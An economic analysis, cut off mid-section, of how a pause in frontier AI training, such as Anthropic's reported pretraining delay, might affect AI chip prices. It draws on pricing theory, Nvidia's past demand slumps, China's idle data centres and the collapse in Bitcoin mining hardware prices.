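On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining for its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models. Customers can still use its current models. The delay doesn't cover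 the rest of the company's R&D, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

Rents were already falling when Amodei made the announcement. By then SpaceX had cut its prices, and on the index that Parekh cites, the rent for an H200 had dropped 16% since early November. The Information had described "a sudden overhang of supply". SemiAnalysis reported a fall in B300 contract rents in early December, but it covered the previous month, so most of it must have come before the news. Orders showed no obvious change. On 1 December Nvidia's finance chief still saw more demand than the company could meet.

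The delay may have affected rents slightly before the public heard of it, because Anthropic had planned to start in November. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on 50,000 H200s, about 4% of the computing it used at the end of 2025. There is no evidence that the two decisions are connected, and H200s are older chips that a company might give up anyway when newer ones arrive.

The delay is too small to noticeably affect the chip market. Anthropic used about 7% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If R&D takes 60–67% of that and final runs take 10–20% of R&D, the postponed work is 0.4–1% of the world total. Anthropic could use those chips for experiments or inference in the meantime. It still planned to start the run in January, so it had no reason to cancel chips it had ordered for later years.

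## What does pricing theory predict when demand falls?

If a halt removed 30% of chip orders, chip prices would not necessarily fall by 30%, because a seller without close rivals sets its own price and may earn more by making fewer chips than by charging less. The size of any price cut depends mainly on how strongly the remaining buyers respond to price.

### The Lerner rule

Suppose a single seller can make each additional chip at a constant cost c. If it lowers its price p by 1%, it loses 1% of p on every chip it was already selling. In return it sells e% more chips, where e is the price elasticity of demand, and each of those earns p − c. At the most profitable price the loss and the gain are equal, so p = e × (p − c), or

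(p − c) / p = 1 / e.

The left side is the gross margin, as long as c is the cost of making one more unit. The economist Abba Lerner proposed this ratio in 1934 as a measure of monopoly power. *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, by Elzinga and Mills, describes a 1995 case in which the US Department of Justice used the rule against Kodak. The department's expert estimated an elasticity of 2 for Kodak's film and concluded that the price was twice the marginal cost. The court did not accept this as proof of market power, because Kodak also had enormous fixed costs. Nvidia could make the same defence, since it pays for research out of its margin. But fixed costs don't affect which price earns the most profit, so the rule can still help predict what happens after demand falls.

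A margin of 75% corresponds to an elasticity of 1.33. The number of buyers doesn't appear in the rule, so if half of them left and the rest were just as sensitive to price as before, the most profitable price would stay the same. If the elasticity rose to 2, the most profitable margin would fall to 50%, which would halve the price.

The elasticity here is that of demand for the seller's own product, so it includes customers who switch to a rival. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the market for AI models and separates two responses to a higher price. Customers can switch suppliers, or they can stay and use fewer tokens. The elasticities of these two responses must add up to more than one, because otherwise the seller could earn more by raising its price.

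Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find short-run price elasticities of demand for tokens just above one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, although hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines are very sensitive to cost. Chips are only part of the cost of a token, so total demand for chips probably responds even less to their price. If the elasticity of demand for chips is below one, Nvidia could profitably charge more, unless higher prices would drive customers to rivals. Its queue of buyers also suggests that it could charge more.

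### One market and several kinds of fall

The Lerner rule in this form assumes that the seller can make as many chips as it likes. To include a shortage, take the chip from the earlier examples, which costs $10,000 to make, and suppose that factories can produce at most 5 million a year. With the price P in thousands of dollars and the quantity Q in millions, let demand be

P = 60 − 4Q.

The buyer willing to pay the most would pay $60,000, and each further million chips sold requires a price $4,000 lower. Because the lower price applies to every chip, an extra chip adds only 60 − 8Q thousand dollars to revenue, where Q is the number of chips sold in millions. The seller would like to expand until this equals its unit cost of $10,000, at 6.25 million chips and a price of $35,000. It can make only 5 million, so it charges $40,000. Of its $30,000 margin, $5,000 comes from scarcity and $25,000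 from market power.

If half the buyers leave at every price, demand becomes P = 60 − 8Q. Extra revenue is then 60 − 16Q, which equals 10 when Q is 3.125, and the best price is $35,000. Sales fall by 37.5%, but the price falls by only 12.5%. The price falls only because the shortage ends. Once a fifth of the buyers have left, the factories have spare capacity, and the price stays at $35,000 whether 30% or 70% leave.

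Nvidia may cut its price even less than that. In this example, a seller that met 85% of demand, as Nvidia expected to do in August, would charge about $36,500. Its price would fall only 4% when the queue disappeared.

The outcome is very different if nobody leaves but every buyer is willing to pay half as much. Demand becomes P = 30 − 2Q, and the seller's most profitable price is $20,000, half the old price. It still sells 5 million chips. The total amount that all potential buyers would be willing to pay for chips falls from $450 billion to $225 billion in both cases, but FLOP per dollar rises by 14% when half the buyers leave and doubles when every buyer is willing to pay half as much.

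A seller may also have paid for its parts before demand fell. Suppose half the buyers leave and the seller already has parts for 5 million chips that it can't return or use elsewhere. An extra chip then costs it nothing, so it earns the most by charging $30,000, selling 3.75 million chips and leaving the other parts unused. But it has little incentive to cut the price that far, because it would bring in $112.5 billion, only $3.1 billion more than at $35,000. If it wrote off the unused parts, its reported margin would drop to 56%, even though its price had fallen by only a quarter.

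Full competition would bring the price down to $10,000, but only if the competing firms could together make 6.25 million chips. If industry capacity stayed at 5 million, the price would fall only to $20,000. Before the fall in demand, competition would not have lowered the price, because buyers would have bid $40,000 for the available chips.

| Change in the market | Price | Chips sold (millions) | Gain in FLOP per dollar |
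|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Half the buyers leave | $35,000 | 3.125 | 1.14 |
| Half leave, and the seller has already paid for its parts | $30,000 | 3.75 | 1.33 |
| Every buyer's willingness to pay halves | $20,000 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Half leave, with full competition and enough capacity | $10,000 | 6.25 | 4.0 |

A halt to frontier R&D would mostly resemble buyers leaving, because companies would stop ordering chips for research clusters while those serving existing models would still need them. Buyers would be willing to pay less for each chip if they lost confidence in AI's future income, or if token prices fell and each chip earned less. Some buyers could easily leave at the same time as the rest became willing to pay less. If half the buyers left and the others halved what they would pay, the price would again be $20,000, but sales would drop to 2.5 million.

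The best price also depends on which buyers leave. In the half-the-buyers case, keen and reluctant customers leave in equal proportion. Suppose instead that the seller loses everyone who would pay more than $50,000. They buy 2.5 million chips, so the immediate loss of sales is the same, but demand becomes P = 50 − 4Q and the best price is $30,000 instead of $35,000. If the seller instead lost the customers who would pay between $40,000 and $50,000, it would earn the same by cutting the price to $30,000 as by raising it to $50,000 and serving only the keenest customers.

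Frontier developers are probably among the buyers willing to pay the most for chips, judging by how much extra Anthropic has paid for short-term capacity. If so, a training halt would lower prices by more than the random case suggests. But these companies also need chips to serve customers who pay well, and nobody outside them knows how much they value a chip for training or for serving customers.

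The $20,000 result depends on the shape of the demand curve. On a straight-line demand curve, buyers become more sensitive to price as the price approaches the most that anyone would pay. If this sensitivity (the elasticity) were the same at every price, halving everyone's willingness to pay would reduce sales but leave the most profitable price unchanged.

### Rivals with spare capacity

Treating Nvidia as a single seller is a reasonable start. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts its market share above 80% and concludes that its own pricing decisions largely set prices. A version of the Lerner rule by the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner, which Elzinga and Mills discuss, allows for a dominant firm with smaller rivals. Write s for the dominant firm's share, e for the elasticity of the whole market's demand and f for the percentage by which rivals expand when the price rises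 by 1%. The margin is then

m = s / (e + (1 − s) × f).

During a shortage, the elasticity of rivals' supply, f, is close to zero because rivals cannot get more memory or packaging either. If the dominant firm has an 80% share and f is zero, the example's price of $35,000 implies a market elasticity of 1.12. If a halt freed capacity and f rose to 1, the same formula would give a price of about $25,000, or about $19,000 if f rose to 3. These figures are for a constant 80% share, and the price would fall further if rivals won more of the market.

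The formula treats all chips as interchangeable, but software ties many customers to Nvidia, so an idle AMD chip puts less pressure on Nvidia's price than the formula implies. Still, prices could fall far more when rivals have spare capacity than when a monopolist loses some of its buyers.

### Competing with chips already sold

An AI chip works for years, so a customer who buys one in January doesn't need to buy it again in July. In the example with half the buyers gone, 3.125 million chips go to customers who pay $35,000. The remaining customers value a chip at less than that, so the seller can earn more by offering them a lower price. Its best second price is $22,500, its third is $16,250, and each later price halves the remaining gap to $10,000.

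Buyers who expect these cuts have a reason to wait. Coase (1972) described an extreme case in *Durability and Monopoly*, in which one person owned all the land in the United States and sold some of it at a monopoly price. The owner would then be tempted to sell more to the remaining buyers at a lower price, and then to cut the price again. If the cuts could come quickly, buyers would refuse to pay much above cost even at the start. According to this argument, known as the Coase conjecture, a monopolist that sells a durable good loses its market power because it competes with its own future sales.

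*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow, 1982) gives a formal version with two periods, in which the effect is milder. To apply it here, suppose that half the buyers have gone and a chip lasts two years. A year's use of a chip is worth 30 − 4Q, where Q is the number of chips in operation. Two years' use is therefore worth 60 − 8Q, as before.

A seller that could convince buyers it would make no chips in the second year would charge $35,000 per chip and sell 3.125 million. If it can't convince them, buyers know it will want to sell another million in the second year, at $14,000 each for the remaining year of use. They will therefore pay only $32,000 in the first year, and the seller will sell 3 million that year. Its total gross profit falls by about 10%, from $78 billion to $70 billion. The value of a year's use falls from $18,000 to $14,000 as the extra chips arrive, so renters gain more than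 the first buyers do.

Renting out the chips removes the problem. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, explains that a firm that still owns the units it made earlier bears the loss when new units lower their value. This applies to Google's rented TPUs. Nvidia sells its chips, but its revenue guarantees and revenue-sharing deals with smaller clouds give it some of the same incentive not to oversupply the market.

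*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies the durable-goods problem to the AI supply chain. But chips differ from Coase's land in several ways that protect the seller. They age and fail, so owners buy replacements, and *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* (Karp, 1995) shows that a monopolist can keep positive profits when its product depreciates. Costs can also rise with the speed of production. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn, 1986) concludes that the seller then produces more slowly than is best for society, though it eventually produces as much.

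The cost of building capacity also protects the seller's profit. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, prove that even a tiny cost lets the seller keep at least 29.8% of the ordinary monopoly profit. A seller wouldn't build enough factories to serve every customer at once, because they would then sit idle. Buyers know this, so they expect prices to fall slowly and are willing to pay more now. Applied loosely to the example, the bound would leave the seller at least $23 billion of its $78 billion.

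That argument fits a boom, when capacity is short, better than a sudden halt. After a halt, the industry would have capacity built for a much larger market, and buyers could reasonably expect more chips soon. Nvidia could restrain output by giving capacity back to its suppliers, as far as its purchase commitments allow.

Waldman doubts that firms often suffer from Coase's problem when they choose how much to produce. They can build a reputation for holding prices, or sign contracts that promise customers a refund if prices later fall. He expects the problem to be more common in research and new products, where such promises are harder to put in a contract. Nvidia's yearly releases fit his description, since each new generation lowers the value of the chips Nvidia has already sold. Buyers who expect this pay less for the current generation.

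A halt that slowed new chip designs would support the price of existing ones, because buyers would expect them to stay useful for longer. If a buyer expected five useful years from a chip instead of four, at the same yearly rent, the chip would be worth up to 25% more. This could partly offset the effect of losing training customers.

### Used chips as substitutes

The idle training chips would also compete with new ones, and more closely if several old chips can replace a new one. Waldman considers this unrealistic for cars, refrigerators and toasters, but it is more realistic for AI chips because software can spread many workloads over several processors. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) examines clusters of second-hand GPUs for running language models and reports that the price of a used V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, fell from about $215 to $50–60 in two years. Data centres were retiring more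 of them than buyers wanted.

Old chips need more electricity and space for the same work, which makes them poor substitutes where power is scarce. Chips that a training halt freed would be much newer. If 2.5 million of them came onto the market and were as good as new, the seller in the original example would face

P = 60 − 4 × (Q + 2.5) = 50 − 4Q.

Demand here is the same as when the buyers willing to pay the most leave, so the best price is again $30,000. The effect would be the same if owners kept their chips and moved them to inference.

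### Bargaining with a few large customers

All these examples have many small buyers who either pay the posted price or don't buy. Nvidia's market looks different. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that demand for AI semiconductors comes mainly from a few large cloud companies and frontier-model companies, and such customers negotiate.

Coase's argument is weaker when there are few buyers. In *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989) show that his conjecture fails when the number of buyers is finite, as does Bulow's result that renting is always more profitable than selling. A small buyer can wait for the price to fall after others have bought, but a large buyer may gain nothing by waiting if the seller won't cut the price until that buyer has bought. This could lead to a standoff. *Inefficient sales delays by a durable-good monopoly* (2013)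 offers an explanation for slow adoption and unscheduled price cuts in markets with a finite number of buyers. If AI chips followed that pattern, prices might hold for some time after a halt and then drop without warning.

But large customers can also demand a share of the profit, especially when chips are plentiful. During the shortage in the example, a cloud company has little leverage because the seller can get $40,000 for the same chip from someone else. When factories are idle, a seller that loses the deal saves only the $10,000 it would have spent making the chip. If the customer values the chip at $50,000 and has no alternative, an even split of the gain gives a price of $30,000. If the customer can get an equally good chip of its own design for $20,000, it won't pay more than that, and an even split gives $15,000.

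The even split is only an assumption, but it shows why the end of a shortage could matter more to Google or Amazon than to a small cloud company. Contracts that promise every customer the lowest price would discourage selective discounts, because the seller could not cut one buyer's price without cutting it for all.

### Forced sales

Used chips can sell for less than they are worth to their best users if those users don't have the money to buy them. Shleifer and Vishny (1992) made this argument for specialised assets in general in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*. When a company in financial trouble has to sell equipment, the firms that could make the best use of it are in the same industry. A downturn is likely to have hurt them as well, leaving them with less money to buy it.

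In the earlier example, half the buyers have left the market and customers have bought new chips at $35,000. Now suppose a bankrupt cloud company has to sell another million chips that are as good as new. If everyone who still wants a chip can pay, the chips sell for $27,000 each. If only half of them can raise the money, the seller has to accept bids from buyers who value the chips less, and the price drops to $19,000. If only a quarter can pay, it drops to $3,000. While such sales lasted, nobody would pay $35,000 for an equivalent new chip, and at $3,000 a used chip would sell for less than a new one costs to make.

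AI chips partly fit this theory. They have few uses outside AI, but they move easily between training and inference and from one company to another. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft earn large profits from other businesses and could buy cheap chips in a slump, which would limit the discount. Specialist clouds that have borrowed against their GPUs are more likely to be forced to sell. *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value, and Endogenous Capital Structure Heterogeneity* (2021) adds that discounts grow steeper when a company's peers also have more debt, since more of them must sell at the same time and fewer can buy. Plenty of solvent buyers would remain if training halted while demand for inference stayed healthy, but there might not be enough of them in a market crash.

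A forced sale changes who owns a chip, but if the new owner keeps it running, the supply of computing stays the same and rents need not fall. FLOP per dollar could therefore rise sharply for the few buyers with cash but hardly change for renters. The low purchase price would last only until other buyers could borrow again.

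## What happened when demand for GPUs and AI chips fell before?

In the pricing model, a seller that loses half its buyers mostly makes fewer chips and cuts its price only a little. Nvidia has lost a large group of buyers three times since 2018. Its accounts show its losses on unsold stock fairly clearly, but its price cuts less clearly. China's empty data centres of 2024 and 2025 add some evidence on rental prices.

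Unsold stock can lower Nvidia's reported margin even if its prices stay the same. When Nvidia expects to sell stock at a loss or not at all, it records the loss at once, as a charge that counts towards the cost of sales. With R for revenue, C for the cost of the products it sold and W for the charge, the gross margin is

(R − C − W) / R = (1 − C / R) − W / R.

A price cut raises C / R, because each product brings in less revenue for the same cost. A charge raises W / R but doesn't change what customers pay. Adding the charge back to the reported margin therefore better shows what happened to prices.

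### The 2018 cryptocurrency slump

People who "mine" cryptocurrencies such as Ether earn coins by running huge numbers of simple calculations, which GPUs do well. In 2017 miners bought so many of Nvidia's gaming cards that there were widespread shortages. When the cryptocurrency boom ended, distributors and retailers had far more midrange cards than gamers wanted.

NVIDIA's gross margin fell from 63.3% to 60.4% in the quarter to October 2018, and its inventory had grown from $0.8 billion in January to $1.4 billion (NVIDIA, 2018). Kelleher (2018), in *Nvidia’s Stock Plunges as Much as 19%*, reports that Huang admitted the "crypto hangover" was worse and lasted longer than he expected.

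Retail prices for graphics cards fell slowly after cryptocurrency mining collapsed. Peddie reports in *Nvidia's Q3 FY19 results* that prices took longer than expected to return to normal, and the surplus took longer than expected to sell. Shops that had paid boom prices for their stock probably didn't want to sell it at a loss.

Nvidia responded by cutting supply. Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips* reports that Nvidia planned to suspend production of some parts for a quarter so that the excess stock could sell. Kress, who was already Nvidia's finance chief, expected the correction to take one or two quarters.

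In the next quarter, Nvidia's revenue was $2.2 billion, well below the $2.7 billion it had forecast. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia’s Q4 FY19 results* shows that gaming revenue fell 46% from the previous quarter. Data-centre revenue also fell, by 14%, as customers of all kinds slowed their purchases, but it was still 12% higher than a year earlier.

Nvidia's margin for that quarter was 54.7%, down 8.6 percentage points from the summer. A charge of $128 million for surplus memory, circuit boards and other components accounts for 5.8 of those points. If the other 2.8 points came entirely from lower prices, and unit costs and product mix stayed the same, Nvidia's prices fell by about 7% on average.

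The margin recovered before sales did. NVIDIA (2020) reported that revenue fell 7% in the following fiscal year, but the margin rose slightly from the year of the slump, to 62.0%. Operating expenses, which include research, rose 16%.

### The 2022 slump in gaming and mining

The second slump came when a weak economy and lockdowns in China reduced demand for gaming cards after a long shortage, and mining became less profitable. NVIDIA said in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that it could not tell how much of the fall in gaming demand came from miners.

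| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Gross margin | Margin without the main charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $3.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 65.5% | – |
| July 2022 | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| October 2022 | $1.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 53.6% | 64.2% |
| January 2023 | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion | 63.3% | – |

Nvidia's margin fell by 22 points in the quarter to July, and 20 of those points came from a $1.34 billion charge. About $570 million of the charge was for inventory Nvidia held. Another $650 million was for parts it had promised to buy but no longer needed, and for penalties it owed suppliers for cancelled orders and unused capacity. The remaining $122 million was for warranty claims.

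Lower prices can therefore explain at most a small part of the fall in the company-wide margin, although the cuts on gaming cards may have been substantial. Nvidia mentions "pricing programs", in practice discounts, for the distributors and card makers that buy its gaming chips. It doesn't say how large the discounts were, but the accounts allow a rough estimate.

Suppose that all of Nvidia's products earned a 65.5% margin in the quarter to May, and that only the gaming margin changed after that. The gaming margin would have had to fall to 59% to bring the company-wide margin, excluding the charge, down to 63.5%. If unit costs stayed the same, that implies a 16% price cut.

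The true cut may have been larger, because data-centre chips probably had higher margins than gaming cards. If Nvidia's other products earned a 72% margin, the gaming margin must have fallen from 57% to 44%, implying a price cut of 24%. The 72% is a guess, and the cut would be smaller if we allowed for costs that don't shrink when Nvidia sells fewer cards. A reasonable estimate is that card makers and distributors paid about a fifth less, while the company-wide margin without the charge barely moved.

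Nvidia also shipped fewer cards than gamers were buying, so that shops could sell their existing stock. Its gaming revenue fell 57% from the quarter ending in May to the quarter ending in October. Part of that fall was deliberate, so it overstates the fall in demand from gamers.

#### The end of Ethereum mining

In September 2022 Ethereum, the network behind Ether, switched to a method of checking transactions that doesn't need mining. The switch was a collective decision, and it ended one of the main uses of GPUs on a known date. The cards were still legal to sell and useful for other work. A training halt would have a similar effect on training chips.

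Nvidia believed that the switch may have led miners to sell used cards in some markets, which could have hurt sales of its new products, especially the cheaper ones. It did not quantify the effect. The weak economy had already cut demand by then, and gaming revenue rose again in the next quarter, so used cards don't seem to have hurt Nvidia's sales for long.

#### Expensive new cards

Nvidia charged high prices for its next generation of gaming cards rather than using low prices to restore demand. It launched the RTX 4080 in November 2022 at $1,199, compared with $699 for the RTX 3080 two years earlier. The high price made it easier to clear older cards, which would have been almost unsaleable alongside a cheap and much faster one. In January 2024 Nvidia lowered the price by introducing a slightly faster version, the RTX 4080 Super, at $999.

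The new generation helped gaming revenue grow by 16% in the quarter to January 2023, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*. Buyers gained little from the slump, because older cards were discounted for only a few months and the improved new ones cost much more.

#### Data-centre chips and research

Nvidia took a further charge of $702 million in the quarter to October, largely because of weak data-centre demand in China. For the whole year it wrote off $2.17 billion of gaming and data-centre products from its Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Its data-centre revenue still grew 41% that year, thanks mainly to the large American cloud companies.

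The US government also restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China that autumn. Nvidia made up most of the lost sales by selling Chinese customers alternative products.

Nvidia increased its spending on research and development during the slump. In the quarter to October it spent $1.9 billion, 39% more than a year earlier, even though revenue had fallen 17% and free cash flow was negative. It could afford this for a few quarters because it had $13 billion in cash and a growing data-centre business. A short fall in profits therefore need not delay the next chip, but a company that expected years of weak demand might spend less on research.

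By the spring of 2023 the slump was over. NVIDIA (2023) reported a margin of 64.6% and a 19% rise in revenue in one quarter. It was increasing supply to meet surging demand for its data-centre chips.

### The H20 in 2024

The H20 case is the only one of these that began with an AI chip. Nvidia introduced the chip for China in late 2023, after the US government tightened its export rules. To comply, Nvidia limited the H20 to about 15% of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, but gave it more memory.

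Nvidia's H20 sold badly in China at first. Potkin (2024) reports in *Exclusive-Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say* that supply was abundant and that distributors were asking around 100,000 yuan (about $13,800) for an H20. Huawei's rival chip, the Ascend 910B, cost more than 120,000 yuan. Public procurement records from the previous six months showed five state-linked buyers interested in the H20 and more than a dozen in the 910B.

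Potkin's sources compare the H20's price with Huawei's but don't give an earlier price for the H20, so the size of the cut is unclear. But Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the H20 cost more to make than the H100 because of its extra memory and sold for half as much, which he called "a dramatic decrease in margin".

Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $5,346 to manufacture. If the H20 cost at least that much and Nvidia received no more than the distributors' price, its margin on the H20 was at most 61%, compared with about 82% on an H100 sold for $30,000.

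In China, unlike elsewhere, Nvidia had to compete with Huawei and faced a government that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei had a chip that beat the H20 on some measures and was about to ship far more of them. In September, regulators reportedly issued guidance that steered AI companies away from the H20 (Meyer, 2024, *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*). Competition and political pressure cut Nvidia's margin on the H20 far more than the loss of gamers and miners had cut its company-wide margin.

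Even so, the H20 gave Chinese buyers only about 30% as much peak 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the H100, because it had 15% of the speed at half the price. It was a better buy for inference, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

Demand then recovered, and no one reported a further collapse in price. By early April 2025, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in less than a full quarter.

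### The H20 after the licence rule

Nvidia learned of the licence requirement for its H20 chips on 9 April 2025. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one (NVIDIA, 2025). Its margin fell from 73.0% to 60.5%, and a $4.5 billion charge accounted for 10.3 points of that fall.

These figures also give a second estimate of the H20's margin. If the charge covered the cost of the $10.5 billion in lost sales, cost was 43% of the price and the margin was 57%. The stock covered by the charge may not match the lost sales exactly, but the result is consistent with the estimate of 61% or lower based on the 2024 price.

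The most obvious reason Nvidia wrote down its H20 chips instead of selling them cheaply is that Chinese customers could not legally buy them at any price without a licence. Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, and most customers elsewhere could buy a much faster chip.

A write-down also doesn't commit a company to scrapping anything. It records an expected loss, and Nvidia remained free to sell the chips later. Some of the charge was for components that suppliers had yet to deliver, which Nvidia could not have sold as finished H20s. The company had warned in April that the charge might reach $5.5 billion, but it was smaller because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

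In August 2025, Nvidia reported that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge. If the $180 million was the full cost of those chips, they sold for about 3.6 times what they cost to make, which is well above a clearance price. Some of their cost may have fallen outside the charge, though, which would make the multiple lower.

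Cheap H20s could also have taken sales from Nvidia's better chips. Two H20s have as much memory as one B200, so they might replace it for some inference work. Selling two for $6,000 each would bring in $12,000, but if the customer then didn't buy a B200, Nvidia would lose about $28,600 of gross profit.

This risk was small in 2025, when Nvidia could have sold the B200 to another buyer. It would matter much more in a slump, when every lost sale would leave factory capacity idle. Nvidia would then have a stronger reason to keep surplus older chips off the market, or to sell them only where they didn't compete with new ones.

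Despite the loss of the Chinese market, NVIDIA's revenue grew 6% in the next quarter, and its margin was 72.4% (NVIDIA, 2025). By October the margin was higher than before the charge.

### China's empty data centres

Many of China's new AI data centres had few customers even as Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of H20s to the country. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (Chen, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, cites Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments and companies with little experience of the business had rushed to build, and many of them had planned to rent out GPUs to developers that trained their own models.

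Demand for training weakened when the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download, and fewer firms saw a point in training their own. Demand for inference was growing, but many of the new data centres could not serve it well because their owners had chosen remote regions with cheap land and power. Those locations suit training, but a chatbot needs to respond quickly, so its operator prefers a site closer to users.

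The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell 58%, from around 180,000 yuan at the peak to 75,000 yuan by early 2025. For one chip, that is a fall from about $4.25 to $1.77 an hour, at the exchange rate that South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024) used for the H20.

The glut may not have been the main cause. H100 rents also fell outside China, where SemiAnalysis put one-year contracts at $1.80–2.10 an hour in the second quarter of 2025, so Chinese renters ended up paying about what everyone else paid. The earlier Chinese price probably included a premium because the US government had banned the chip from China in 2022, and much of the fall may have been the loss of that premium.

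Rents in China apparently did not fall well below the level in other countries, although they should have if the 80% idle capacity had been fully usable. This suggests that much of the idle capacity was in the wrong place, poorly built or equipped with chips that few developers wanted. Chinese companies also spent $4.6 billion on H20s in early 2025, which suggests that they were short of good chips in good locations even while other chips stood unused.

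This is a reason to doubt that every chip freed by a training halt would move smoothly to inference. Frontier developers own or rent much better hardware than a provincial Chinese data centre, and they already switch chips between training and inference. But some have built huge training sites in remote areas, and these might earn less from users than their chips' speed suggests.

### What the slumps imply for a training halt

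In all three of Nvidia's slumps, most of the fall in its margin came from charges for stock.

| Episode | Fall in sales | Fall in gross margin | Points due to charges | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining slump, 2018 | Gaming revenue down 46% in a quarter | 8.6 points | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Gaming and mining slump, 2022 | Gaming revenue down 44% in a quarter | 22.0 points | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| H20 licence rule, 2025 | Sales to China stopped | 12.5 points | 10.3 | 2.2 |

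If the figures in the last column were due entirely to price cuts, customers got 6–8% more for their money on average. Even that is too high for 2025, because demand for Nvidia's other chips was strong and it had no need to cut their prices. In 2018 and 2022, the cuts on gaming cards were larger than the average.

The 2022 figures fit the pricing model surprisingly well. The model predicts that if a seller has already paid for its parts and half its buyers leave, its price and the number of chips it sells will each fall 25%, reducing revenue by 44%. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44% in the quarter to July. If Nvidia cut prices by 24%, the larger of the estimates, it would have sold 26% fewer cards. The match is partly luck, since the price estimate depends on a guess about margins and Nvidia was holding back shipments. But it supports the view that Nvidia would respond to a loss of buyers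 by cutting both output and prices, and that prices would stay well above cost.

A halt could hit Nvidia much harder than these slumps did. In early 2022 gaming brought in 44% of its revenue. When gaming sales collapsed, data-centre sales, which were about as large, held steady. Data-centre products now account for about 90% of revenue, so no other business could make up for a deep fall in orders for AI chips. Nvidia would have to rely on sales of chips for inference to support its revenue, as it relied on data-centre sales in 2022.

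Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers have also grown, from $9.6 billion in May 2022 (1.2 times its quarterly revenue) to $390 billion by October 2026 (3.4 times). During fiscal 2023 it wrote off $1.13 billion of commitments, about 12% of the May 2022 total. Writing off the same share of the $390 billion would cost about $46 billion and lower its margin by 40 percentage points for one quarter. Nvidia could then report a margin of 35% without having cut its chip prices. Investors and researchers who used that margin to calculate FLOP per dollar would find an increase that buyers did not get.

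Large commitments could also lead to real price cuts, as in the model's case of a seller that has already paid for its parts. Between May 2022 and January 2023, Nvidia cut its commitments by almost half, to $4.9 billion, which limited the pressure to sell. Cutting $390 billion of commitments would be harder if memory makers and TSMC were also losing orders from their other customers.

The H20 licence rule is the closest case to a fall in demand caused by policy, but it is weak evidence on prices. It banned sales to the buyers who wanted the chip, whereas a training halt would leave AI chips legal to sell for inference. It also affected only one product in one country, while the rest of the world was short of chips. The H20's weak early sales in 2024 are better evidence, because Nvidia was free to sell the chip, supply was plentiful and Huawei offered an alternative. Nvidia accepted a margin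 of around 60% or less on the H20 at that time. At a 60% margin, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $16,000 instead of $35,000, and FLOP per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.2.

The effect on prices would also depend on how long a halt lasted. Nvidia's margin recovered within about a year of each slump, and within two quarters in 2022. Buyers had little time to force prices down before a new source of demand appeared, such as the rush for AI chips in 2023. In a halt of several years, Nvidia could not count on new demand arriving so quickly, and holding prices up while unsold chips lost value might no longer be profitable.

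## What do collapses in other hardware markets show?

Nvidia recovered from each of its slumps within about a year, and its prices stayed well above cost. Sellers in some other hardware markets did much worse. The price of Bitcoin mining machines fell by almost 90%, and memory makers sold chips below cost for months. After 2001, bankrupt internet and telecom companies sold nearly new network equipment for a small fraction of its original price. But Cisco, which had made much of that equipment, soon earned a higher margin than before.

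### Bitcoin mining machines

A Bitcoin mining machine contains chips that repeat a single calculation, and miners earn coins in proportion to how fast their machines do it. Unlike the GPUs that people used to mine Ether, these machines have no other use. Buyers compare them in dollars per terahash, the price of a trillion calculations per second, which is the inverse of a measure like FLOP per dollar.

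*Hashrate Index 2022 Year In Review* (Harper, Mellerud and colleagues, 2023) gives market prices for three classes of machine, sorted by how much electricity they need.

| Class of machine | High in 2021 | Low in 2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | $119.25 | $14.88 | 88% |
| Middle | $96.43 | $9.92 | 90% |
| Least efficient | $52.85 | $4.72 | 91% |

Prices for Bitcoin ASIC miners peaked on 7 May 2021, according to FXStreet's *Bitcoin ASIC miner prices hovering at lows not seen in years* (2022), and reached their low at the end of December 2022. In less than 20 months, the price per unit of mining speed fell to one-eighth of its peak for the same class of machine.

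Prices fell because the machines earned less. The Bitcoin network pays out a nearly fixed number of coins a day, however many machines compete for them. With B for the coins paid out, p for the price of a coin and H for the combined speed of all machines, the daily income per terahash is

B × p / H.

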